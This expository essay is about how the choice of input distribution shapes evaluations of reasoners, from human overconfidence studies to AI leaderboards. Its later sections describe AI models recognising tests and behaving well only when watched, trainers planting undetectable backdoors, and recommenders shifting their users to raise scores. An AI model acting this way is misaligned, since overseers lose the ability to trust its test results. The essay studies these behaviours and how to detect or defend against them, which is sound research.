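The psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1990 that researchers could explain much of human thinking by working out which behaviour would be best in the environment to which the mind has adapted. In his method, called rational analysis, the researcher specifies the goal of a mental ability, models the environment, assumes as little as possible about the mind's limits, derives the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the model and tries again.

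Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this to memory in 1991. They treated the environment as a stream of demands for information, which they measured using words in New York Times headlines, words adults said to children, and the senders of Anderson's email. The longer it had been since an item last appeared, the less likely it was to appear again that day. The decline approximately followed a power law, in which each doubling of the gap reduces the odds by the same factor. Human forgetting follows a similar curve, so it may reflect a sensible estimate of what someone will need next.

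Gerd Gigerenzer's theory of ecological rationality concerns how well a simple rule fits a particular environment. One such rule is to judge that a city you have heard of is larger than one you haven't. This works well where large cities get more attention, but would be useless for judging which of two cities is further north. Here the environment is a class of objects together with the cues that help people judge them. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, give the example of the Bundesliga, the top football league in West Germany. When only one of two West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants had a team in the league, it was the larger of the two in 91% of cases. The cue doesn't help people compare cities outside West Germany, such as Hyderabad and Islamabad.

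Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths start from bounded optimality in their resource-rational analysis. They look for the mental strategy with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking

The environment includes both the problems that arise and the penalty for spending time on them. Suppose someone estimates a quantity by recalling n similar cases, with an average squared error of 100/n and a time penalty of 1 per case. The total, 100/n + n, is lowest at 10 cases. In a more variable environment where the error is 400/n, the total is lowest at 20 cases. Someone who still recalled only 10 would have a total of 50 instead of 40.

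These theories are open to abuse if the researcher infers the environment from the behaviour it is meant to explain. A researcher who can adjust both the problems and the costs can make almost any habit look optimal. Anderson and Schooler's headlines are more convincing because nobody chose them to fit the forgetting curve. The period the environment comes from also matters. A habit that suited the conditions in which people evolved may do badly in an office, and an evaluator who cares only about the office has no reason to excuse it.

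### Sixty-five cities

By 1991, psychologists had plenty of evidence that people overestimate how much they know. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a question and say how confident they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they get right. Warnings, rewards and clearer instructions had done little to reduce it.

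Gigerenzer and his co-authors suspected that people looked overconfident because of how the questions were chosen. They proposed that someone who doesn't know the answer looks for a cue, such as which city has a team in the top football league, and reports the cue's usual success rate as their confidence. If people have learned these rates from experience, their confidence should be about right for questions drawn at random from a familiar class. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is further north (Rome is). Suppose the football cue misleads in nine of 100 pairs of cities. If a quiz writer keeps all nine and adds nine ordinary pairs, people who rely on the cue will be 91% confident but right only 50% of the time.

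To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and drew 25 at random. They asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. In a second experiment, 97 new students answered the general-knowledge questions and 210 questions about a new random sample of 21 cities. This time the researchers stressed to them that, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right.

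| Experiment and questions | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| First, random cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Second, general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| Second, random cities | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |

When students in the first experiment said they were certain, they were right 72.4% of the time on general-knowledge questions and 90.8% on questions about cities. Warning half of them about overconfidence made no difference, and neither did promising the best performer in each group 20 marks or a bottle of champagne.

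Some overconfidence remained. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were overconfident about the cities, compared with 92 for general knowledge. Among the half of the students who could use a confidence scale from 0% to 100%, average overconfidence about the cities was 3.7 points, about three standard errors above zero.

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested whether city sizes are an easier subject on which to judge one's own knowledge. They picked 50 city questions that were as difficult as the general-knowledge questions. Overconfidence returned at about the same level, so the subject wasn't the reason. But this result is partly automatic, because picking questions that many students got wrong lowers the percentage correct, while confidence falls only if the students sensed that those questions were harder.

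The students also estimated how many questions in each set of 50 they had answered correctly. In the first experiment, their estimates for the general-knowledge questions were only about one too low on average, even though they had been overconfident about single answers. Their estimates for the city questions were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that a student asked about one answer thinks of German cities, but a student asked for a total thinks of earlier tests. The general-knowledge questions resembled those tests, while the questions about randomly chosen cities were easier. If this explanation is right, the same person uses a different input distribution depending on whether a researcher asks about one answer or a total.

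### When random questions still produced overconfidence

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky challenged this explanation in 1992. They drew pairs of American states at random and asked people which had the larger population, the higher voting rate or the higher level of education. People were overconfident on all three. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) reports that average confidence for population was 75%, while 68% of the answers were correct. The other two subjects were harder, and people were more overconfident on them, with about half of their answers correct.

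Griffin and Tversky's explanation, as Tversky (1992) summarised it in *Decision Under Conflict*, was that people focus on how striking the evidence is and think too little about how much they can trust it. They may be impressed by a warm letter of recommendation, for example, without considering whether the writer is credible. Or suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 60% of the time. Four heads in five tosses make it 77% likely that the coin favours heads, and 19 heads in 33 tosses make it 88% likely. Someone who looks mainly at the proportion of heads, 80% against 58%, will be more confident in the weaker evidence. People can make this kind of error even when nobody has selected misleading questions.

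Griffin and Tversky also argued that the questions about German cities might have produced little overconfidence because they were easy. Researchers already knew that overconfidence is greater on hard questions and often turns into underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. Brenner and colleagues found support for this in about 25 datasets, all from randomly sampled questions. Average confidence across all the datasets was about right. But all five with at most 65% correct answers showed overconfidence, averaging 7 points, and all four with more than 78% correct showed underconfidence, averaging 5 points.

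In their own experiment, 206 Stanford students rated their personalities and answered 78 questions with two options each, such as whether they enjoyed gambling. Another 39 students saw only a short personality profile. Some predicted the answers of one person with that profile, and others estimated what percentage of such people gave each answer. The results were practically the same for both groups. Average confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%, so overconfidence was 12.5 points. This counts against the idea that overconfidence disappears when people think in frequencies. It is weaker evidence about the selection of questions, because the researchers chose the questions to cover a wide range of activities and attitudes.

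Cases that nobody selected to be tricky are more relevant. Brenner and colleagues mention that researchers have observed overconfidence in doctors' predictions of pneumonia, economists' forecasts of recession and amateurs' predictions in bridge.

Juslin, who had earlier developed a theory much like Gigerenzer's, reviewed the general-knowledge experiments with Winman and Olsson in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000). They counted a set of questions as representative only if the experimenters had defined a class of objects and sampled from it at random. They classified 35 sets as representative and the other 95 as selected. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but people got 72% of the representative questions right and only 64% of the selected ones. Average overconfidence was therefore 1 percentage point for representative questions and 9 for selected ones.

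To answer the objection about difficulty, Juslin and colleagues compared selected and representative question sets with the same percentage of correct answers, all below 70%. Overconfidence was 10 points in the 29 selected sets and 5 points in the 12 representative ones, with about 65% correct in both. Random sampling therefore halved overconfidence on hard questions but didn't eliminate it. The comparison may understate the effect of selection, because choosing misleading questions also makes a set harder, and matching for difficulty removes that part of the effect.

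Some of the remaining 5 points may come from the way researchers measure overconfidence. People who are guessing are right about half of the time, and the usual scale doesn't let them report less than 50%. Carelessness in using the scale can therefore only raise their average confidence, whereas for people who are certain, at the 100% end, it can only lower it.

Luck in the choice of questions also contributes. Suppose people are exactly 75% confident and 75% accurate on every subject, but each test contains slightly too many easy or hard questions. Tests on which people score 70% will then show 5 points of overconfidence, and tests on which they score 80% will show 5 points of underconfidence. In general, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy,

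slope of overconfidence against accuracy = slope of confidence against accuracy − 1

The hard–easy effect therefore appears unless average confidence rises at least one point for every point of accuracy. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the exact conditions and concluded that all types of judges show the effect in almost all cases. So finding the effect does little to help decide whether people are biased.

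Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 representative sets from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose 6.3 points for each 10-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the margin of error was 2.7 points on either side, so a rise of over 4 points is also compatible with the data. Juslin and colleagues also advise caution, because errors in the two corrections could add up.

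These corrections don't fully explain the result for the American states. Juslin and colleagues estimated that carelessness with the scale would produce about 2 points of overconfidence when 68% of answers are correct, but Griffin and Tversky found 7 points. Selection seems to explain much of the overconfidence in quiz experiments, but probably not all of it. Harvey (1997) found that no single theory adequately explained the many influences on people's confidence.

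Brenner and colleagues also doubted that anyone could define the population of questions that makes up a meaningful field of knowledge, an objection that more data can't settle. In the German experiments, for example, random sampling made all 2,080 pairs of the 65 cities equally likely. Outside the laboratory, a student in Konstanz probably thinks about Munich more often than about Solingen, and may never have wondered whether Solingen is larger than Heidelberg. Gigerenzer and colleagues took the list of cities from the students' environment, but they chose the minimum population and the equal weights themselves. Weights based on how often students compare each pair of cities might have produced a different result.

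### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 1866 the logician John Venn imagined that staying in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. He asked whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should go there.

The two statistics don't determine the answer. Suppose they come from 1,000 English visitors and 1,000 visitors with consumption, and 50 people belong to both groups. All 50 could be among the 100 English visitors who came to no harm, or all 50 could be among the 100 consumptive visitors who didn't benefit. Statistics about those 50 would settle that question, but Smith also belongs to other classes defined by his age, occupation and family history.

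Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but narrower classes usually have less data, which makes their statistics less reliable. If about half of the people in a class benefit, a sample of 10,000 gives the share to within about one percentage point with 95% confidence, while a sample of 25 gives it to within about 20 points. Several equally narrow classes may also overlap, as in Smith's case. Someone has to decide how much precision to give up for relevance, and the choice can change both the advice to Smith and the verdict on the doctor who gave it.

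The same question arises for reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the method that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. This is an average-case standard with a loss of one for each false belief. Like any such standard, it needs an input distribution. It also needs a way to decide which method the believer used.

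Suppose a student in Konstanz believes that one city is larger than another because only the first has a team in the Bundesliga. If the student's method is described as "use the football cue on large West German cities", it is right 91% of the time. If it is described as "answer questions about the size of such cities", the students' results suggest it is right about 72% of the time. If it is described as "use the football cue on questions that a quiz-setter chose to be surprising", it could be right 50% of the time or less. All three descriptions fit what the student did, so whether the belief is justified depends on which one an evaluator picks.

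Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who call this the generality problem, argue that reliabilists need a principled way to choose the description. Always choosing the narrowest one would make every true belief justified, because the narrowest method produces only this belief on this occasion and so is either always right or never right. Some reliabilists reply that psychology can identify the method by finding out which procedure the mind followed. That would help distinguish the football cue from a guess, but the mind follows the same procedure whether the pair of cities came from a random sample or from a quiz-setter.

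In bounded optimality, the program specifies the method exactly, so nobody has to decide how generally to describe it. Only the distribution of environments remains open, and studying the program can't reveal it.

### The deceived twin

If the distribution comes from the reasoner's actual environment, two people can reason in the same way and yet one can count as reasoning worse, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Suppose a twin has had exactly the same experiences as you and reasons in the same way, but all of the twin's experiences come from a powerful deceiver. You see a table and believe that it is there. Your twin has the same experience and forms the same belief, but there is no table. Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised this case against reliabilism in the early 1980s, and philosophers now call it the new evil demon problem.

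Suppose perception is right 95% of the time in your world and never in your twin's. If we score reasoning on the inputs a reasoner actually faces, your belief is justified and your twin's isn't. Yet your twin has made no mistake in reasoning that you haven't, and can't discover the deception. Most people feel that you and your twin are equally justified. If so, that score can't be all we mean by good reasoning.

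Goldman's 1986 reply was to judge methods by their reliability in "normal worlds", meaning possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Those beliefs concern what kinds of objects and events exist and how things usually change. Perception is reliable in normal worlds, so your twin is justified after all. In effect, Goldman replaced the distribution the reasoner faces with one determined by the evaluator's beliefs.

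This gives the answer most people want about the twin, but it creates new problems. Suppose people in another world have a sixth sense that has guided them correctly all their lives. It wouldn't work in worlds like ours, so the beliefs they base on it count as unjustified, which seems as unfair as condemning the twin. It also matters whose general beliefs define "normal". If a community believes that an oracle speaks the truth, the oracle is reliable in all the worlds that fit that belief. By its own standard, the community would be justified in trusting the oracle even if the oracle were always wrong.

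The most serious gap for someone setting a standard is that normal worlds come without weights. Our general beliefs include that physical objects persist and that people sometimes lie, but not what share of questions will be rare, so we can't use them to rank reasoners F and C from the earlier example. We also can't use them to settle the dispute about overconfidence, because normal worlds contain both random pairs of cities and people who write quizzes. The idea can rule out a few bizarre distributions, such as the deceiver's, but leaves open most of the choices an evaluator has to make.

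Goldman gave up the proposal in 1988, partly because it was unclear which general beliefs should count. He instead distinguished strongly justified beliefs, which come from a reliable method, from weakly justified ones. A belief is weakly justified, as your twin's are, if the method is unreliable but the believer isn't at fault and can't find out that it's unreliable.

A similar distinction is useful for judging programs. Suppose the designers of a mail sorter test it carefully on last year's letters, and the postal service then introduces a new kind of postcode without warning. The postal service needs the sorter's score on the new letters to decide whether to keep it, but should use its score on the letters the designers had reason to expect when deciding whether to blame them.

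## Checking whether the choice can be exploited

Even a well-chosen input distribution can lead to the wrong verdict if someone who gains from the result can influence which inputs or scores enter the average. An evaluator can check for this by asking how each party could influence the average and what evidence would reveal it. None of the cases below requires bad intentions.

| Who could gain | What they can do | What gives it away |
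|---|---|---|
| The developer or the evaluator | Report the best of many scores | The score drops on fresh inputs |
| The reasoner under test | Behave differently when it recognises a test | Its behaviour changes when the signs of a test are gone |
| Whoever supplies the inputs | Send the rare inputs on which the reasoner fails | Errors are more common on their inputs than on ones the evaluator drew |
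| The reasoner in use | Change the inputs it will meet later | Later inputs differ between people who saw its answers and people who didn't |

### Reporting the best of many scores

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions of a model, and luck moves each version's test score up or down along a bell curve. On average, the best of the 27 scores will be about two standard deviations too high. A single version would score that high about once in 44 attempts. The first few extra versions raise the best score the most. The best of three is already 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, while the best of 50 is about 2.2 too high.

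The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images, and Google tested ten. The conference abstract says the company that tested 27 versions then published one model, which appeared in second place. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its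 own models on the leaderboard.

The two sides disagree about how much this inflates a rating. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one summary of their simulations, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena, the company that runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such numbers depend on the assumed spread of the versions' ratings. The objection is correct, since a gain of 100 points from ten versions implies an assumed standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 versions implies about 27. LMArena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

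A rough calculation supports the lower figure if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, luck moves a rating by about six points (one standard deviation). The best of 27 versions would then gain about 13 points, and the best of 50 about 14.

A gain of 13 points can still move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. The overlap is a good reason not to call one copy better, but it doesn't address the complaint, because a developer with many attempts can keep the one that scored highest by chance.

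Fresh votes reduce the inflation. If the site adds 2,000 new votes to the 3,000 that a developer used to pick the winner, the 13 points shrink to about eight. If it counts only new votes, the inflation disappears. LMArena promised to mark a model's rating as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena (LMArena's current name), the site introduced a "preliminary" tag in September 2025 for any model that a company tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until enough fresh votes arrive.

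Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three versions at a time. Under the assumptions above, the best of three versions would gain about five points. LMArena instead said it would state explicitly that every company may test several versions before release.

Private testing can also find a version that really is better, which LMArena considers a benefit. But the version that does best on Arena's prompts may not be best for other users. The Decoder reports that Meta acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 that it had optimised for the leaderboard, and that the ordinary version did much worse on the leaderboard. The evaluator can't detect this problem with new votes from the same users, and so needs new inputs from another source.

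Access to the prompts gives a developer another way to fit the test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received about 30% between them. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can train a model to do better on this kind of prompt, but not how many rating points the model would gain on the site.

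Luck inflates the top score even when every developer submits one model and hides nothing. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it adds between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the winner's score on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was luck. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

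Their correction imitates the selection many times:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
2. Note how far the winner's score on this draw exceeds the same model's score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the average.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because luck matters less with 500 tasks than with 268.

The correction has to draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains because the usual method, which draws all 500 again, can fail when several models are nearly tied. To test this, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Keeping the questions secret doesn't remove this kind of luck, and adding more questions reduces it only slowly. Reducing it from 0.9 points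 to 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified would take about nine times as many tasks, or 4,500.

Evaluators can select too, by keeping the surprising questions, as quiz writers do, or by picking a convenient programming language for a universal distribution. Even an open evaluator sometimes changes the mix of prompts. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats, and reported that these prompts tended to be longer and harder and to involve more coding. The change presumably helped models that are good at coding.

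In 2025 Arena also began selling detailed evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. At launch, Arena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, with no preferential treatment. The revenue gives it a motive to favour customers but isn't evidence that it does. An outsider with access to the votes could check by calculating the ranking under the old and new mixes and seeing whether paying customers' models tend to rise.

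### Behaving differently in a test

A test question may contain signs that it is a test, such as an unusually tidy task or an implausible story. A reasoner that notices them can choose to behave well only when someone is checking. Or it may act recklessly during the test because it concludes that nothing in a simulation matters.

Researchers measure this ability by showing a language model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. Their usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect recognition. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Needham and co-authors in which the best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an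 agent.

Li and colleagues measured scores from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models. In each of the three companies' model families they tested, the newest model scored highest. We can't compare these scores directly with those from 2025, because the transcripts and questions differ. Using one fixed set of questions for every model can lower a score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models. Their sample of real use comes from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

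Other studies support this. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability to recognise tests increases with model size, following a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a linear classifier could use each model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

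A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. One way to find out is to read its reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, mentioned that it might be in a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. The problem continues in the 2026 system cards, the reports that companies publish on new models. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and described Claude Mythos 5's rates of recognising tests and reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized."

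Reading a model's reasoning can miss most cases in which it recognises a test. Anthropic also measured unstated recognition in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, the model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In a count of single turns, 7.6% showed clear signs of recognition, and in about six-sevenths of those turns the model wrote nothing about it.

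The effect on an average depends on two rates. Let h be the share of tests that the model recognises and f the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. Suppose it behaves well with probability b when it thinks it is in a test and with probability a otherwise. Then

score in the test = hb + (1 − h)a

score in real use = fb + (1 − f)a

difference = (h − f)(b − a)

If the model's ratings of tests and of real tasks follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.89 it can recognise about 80% of tests while mistaking about 20% of real tasks for tests. Suppose it behaves well 99% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 90% of the time otherwise. It then scores 97.2% in the test and 91.8% in real use, so bad behaviour is almost three times as common in real use as in the test. With an AUROC of 0.76, the two scores would be about 96.2% and 92.8%. Adding more test questions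 of the same kind makes the test score more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the score in real use.

By the formula, an evaluator can shrink the difference by lowering h or raising f, and the difference is zero when the two are equal, however much the model's behaviour depends on its suspicions. An evaluator can lower h by making tests look more like real use, for example by taking real conversations and asking the new model to write the next reply. The model might still notice that the earlier replies aren't its own. Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages in transcripts and found that the transcripts still had signs of which company's model had written them. An evaluator can raise f by mixing tests into real work, so that any task might be a test. But a model that takes a real task for a test may also be less careful about real damage.

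A more direct check is to look for a difference between a and b. Researchers who can access a model's internal activity can suppress the signals associated with recognising a test, then repeat the test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing these signals also changed safety-related behaviour. In the example, complete suppression would lower the score from 97.2% to 90%. Outside evaluators of a closed model can't do this, and if they ask the model whether it has recognised a test, they can't assume it answers honestly.

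Companies have begun to treat behaviour in tests as a risk itself. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low" because of greater uncertainty following incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It had already discussed this reason in an August risk report.

### Sending the inputs on which a reasoner fails

Like Professor Grouse, a supplier of inputs can search for questions that defeat the reasoner. A supplier who also helped build the reasoner may not need to search. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a model can plant a flaw that no efficient user will find by asking the model questions. The flaw lets the trainer change the model's answer to almost any input by altering the input slightly.

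If nobody can find the flaw, the user can try to prevent the supplier's input from triggering it. One way is to ask the model about random inputs instead of the one the supplier sent. This works when the user can work out the answer to the original input from the answers to the random ones, a property called random self-reducibility.

The simplest case is a linear rule on strings of bits. We add two strings bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0, and a rule is linear if the answer for a sum is the sum of the answers. To answer a supplied string x, the user does the following:

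1. Draw a random string r and keep it secret.
2. Ask the model about r and about x + r.
3. Add the two answers. The contribution of r cancels, which leaves the answer for x.

For any x, each of the two questions taken by itself is a uniformly random string. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. Repeating the procedure five times with new random strings and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about one in 13,000. This holds for every x, including one that triggers the flaw still hidden in the model, because the supplier no longer controls which questions the model receives.

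In effect, the user has replaced the supplier's input distribution with the uniform one. An average-case guarantee then becomes a guarantee for each input. Because the user creates the randomness, nobody has to show that real inputs are uniformly distributed.

A similar method works for polynomial rules. Suppose the right answer is a polynomial of degree 3 in the input, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The user picks a random line through x, asks about four other points on it, and calculates the value at x from those four answers. Each point is random by itself, so if 1% of answers on random inputs are wrong, the calculated value is wrong at most 4% of the time. Repetition can again reduce this error.

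*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) extends the approach to cases where the right answers are only close to a linear or polynomial rule, which is more realistic. It also covers "heavy" functions, roughly those that agree with some simple repeating pattern noticeably more often than chance. The methods use only the model's answers, so the user doesn't need its code or parameters.

A related defence uses the suspect model only to label random examples, then trains a new model on them. Suppose the flaw affects one random input in a billion. The chance that 100,000 random examples include an affected input is about one in 10,000, so the new model almost certainly learns nothing about the flaw. But the new model is also guaranteed to be accurate only on average, so a supplier could look for inputs it gets wrong. The defence is complete only if the rule is simple enough for the examples to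 determine it exactly. For a linear rule on 100 bits, 100 well-chosen examples with correct labels are enough.

Most real tasks don't have this structure. A hospital can't add random images to a lung scan and work out the scan's diagnosis from the diagnoses of the resulting images. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and leaves open whether broader families that are common in real data would also work. Until someone finds such families, users of these systems can limit how many attempts a supplier gets, since m attempts make any input at most m times as likely as it would be with one. That protects against blind search but not against a supplier who already knows the flaw.

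Where the random detour is available, it also shows whether someone is choosing the inputs. On random strings, the model's direct answer should differ from the detour answer at most about 3% of the time, because the direct answer is wrong 1% of the time and the detour answer at most 2%. If the two differ on 20% of the strings from one supplier, that supplier's inputs trigger the model's errors far more often than random ones would. The user can then stop accepting them without knowing what the flaw is.

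### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A reasoner can also affect the inputs it meets later, as the navigation service does when its advice causes jams. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. The performative risk of a forecasting rule is its expected loss on the distribution that results from using it. They distinguish two goals. A stable rule has the lowest expected loss of any rule on the distribution that the stable rule produces. An optimal rule has the lowest performative risk, where each rule is judged on the distribution it would itself produce.

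Suppose a central bank publishes a forecast, θ, of next year's inflation in per cent. Firms take the forecast into account when they set prices, so inflation turns out to be

z = 1 + θ/2

The bank's loss is (z − θ)² + z, which counts both forecast error and inflation. Each year the bank retrains by choosing the forecast that would have had the lowest loss on last year's records. Because z is fixed in those records, the best choice is θ = z. Starting from 0, the forecast moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually settles at 2.

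| Forecast θ | Inflation z | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |

The forecast of 2 is stable and perfectly accurate, with a loss of 2. But substituting z into the loss gives

(1 − θ/2)² + 1 + θ/2 = 2 − θ/2 + θ²/4

which is lowest at θ = 1, where the loss is 1.75. The bank does better by forecasting less accurately, because the low forecast holds inflation down. Whether that is good policy or a misleading forecast is a question about what the bank is for. A standard with this loss rewards it either way.

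Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere, like a bowl) and the inputs don't respond too strongly to the forecast. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For example, if inflation were 1 + 3θ/2, the forecasts would go 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable solutions can be far from optimal and develop methods that reduce the performative risk directly. In the example, a bank that tried forecasts of 0 and 2 would see inflation of 1 and 2. From those two points, it could work out how firms respond and then choose θ = 1. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the developer trains on fixed records or on results after deployment, because only training on later results can reward the forecaster for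 changing the outcome.

Past records can reveal such steering. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that an optimal rule need not have the lowest loss on its own distribution. When the bank forecasts 1 and inflation is 1.5, anyone can see afterwards that a forecast of 1.5 would have had a loss of 1.5 instead of 1.75. A capable forecaster that keeps making the same easily corrected error may be benefiting from it. If the loss were only the squared error, the forecast of 2 would be both stable and optimal, with zero loss, and the bank would have no reason to understate inflation.

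But a loss that counts only accuracy can still reward a system for changing people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (David Krueger et al., 2020) discusses a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable. The second is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, the paper's term for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own predictions or behaviour.

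They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there. A system that learns only to predict the next click may have no way to discover that today's recommendations change next month's users. But changing the training can reveal the incentive. Suppose a developer runs two versions for a month each, on similar groups of users, and keeps the one that predicts clicks better at the end. The first version leaves its users as they were and predicts 70% of their clicks. The second turns 40% of its users into people who click only on angry headlines, and predicts 90% of their clicks and 70% of everyone else's. That is 78% overall, so the developer keeps the second version. The developer's choice rewarded the shift, so neither version had to plan anything.

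An evaluator can tell such a shift from an ordinary change in the world by comparing groups. In the example, the developer could show the recommendations to a random half of users and an unchanging list to the other half. If people who click only on angry headlines make up 40% of the first group but 5% of the second after a month, the recommendations probably caused the difference. If they make up 40% of both, something else probably caused the shift. The comparison fails if the groups influence each other, as drivers on the same roads do. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect this kind of drift in a continuous stream of data.

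More recent evidence from Arena shows that language models affect the inputs on which people judge them. When the site inserted comparisons into ordinary chats, each model had to continue a conversation that some model had begun. Arena found that models had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model by the same company, and added a term to its ratings to correct for this. Without the correction, a company whose models wrote more of the earlier replies would gain, though the finding doesn't show that any model shapes conversations on purpose.

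In another of Arena's scores, a model's own behavior determined which of its turns counted. The steerability score, which measures how well an agent follows the user's directions, originally recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. Suppose that in 100 turns each, one model makes ten mistakes and fixes eight, while another makes two and fixes one. The first would score 80% and the second 50%, even though the first leaves more mistakes unfixed. In September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, so that a model also gets credit for not needing a correction.

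## Writing the standard for an AI system

Someone writing an average-case standard for an AI system has to decide which inputs the standard covers, which errors it may average and how to estimate the rare ones. They also have to decide which answers need a separate check and who may change the input distribution later. Suppose an agent pays ten million invoices a year for a company. Most of its mistakes cost a few dollars to correct, but a fraudster who fooled it could steal $50 million.

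### Say which inputs the standard covers

The invoice agent has at least four input distributions. It may be trained on made-up invoices, tested on last year's records and used on this year's, while fraudsters send invoices designed to fool it. The standard should specify which distribution each score describes.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether the distribution is part of a system's objective. In an exchange with Abram Demski, John Wentworth argued that an objective isn't well defined without a distribution. If a developer training a program to flag fraudulent invoices reverses the loss, so that right answers count as wrong, the program learns to flag genuine invoices instead. Swapping the labels "fraudulent" and "genuine" in the training data has the same effect. Wentworth concludes that there is no line between bad data and a bad objective, and that both are failures to specify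 what we want.

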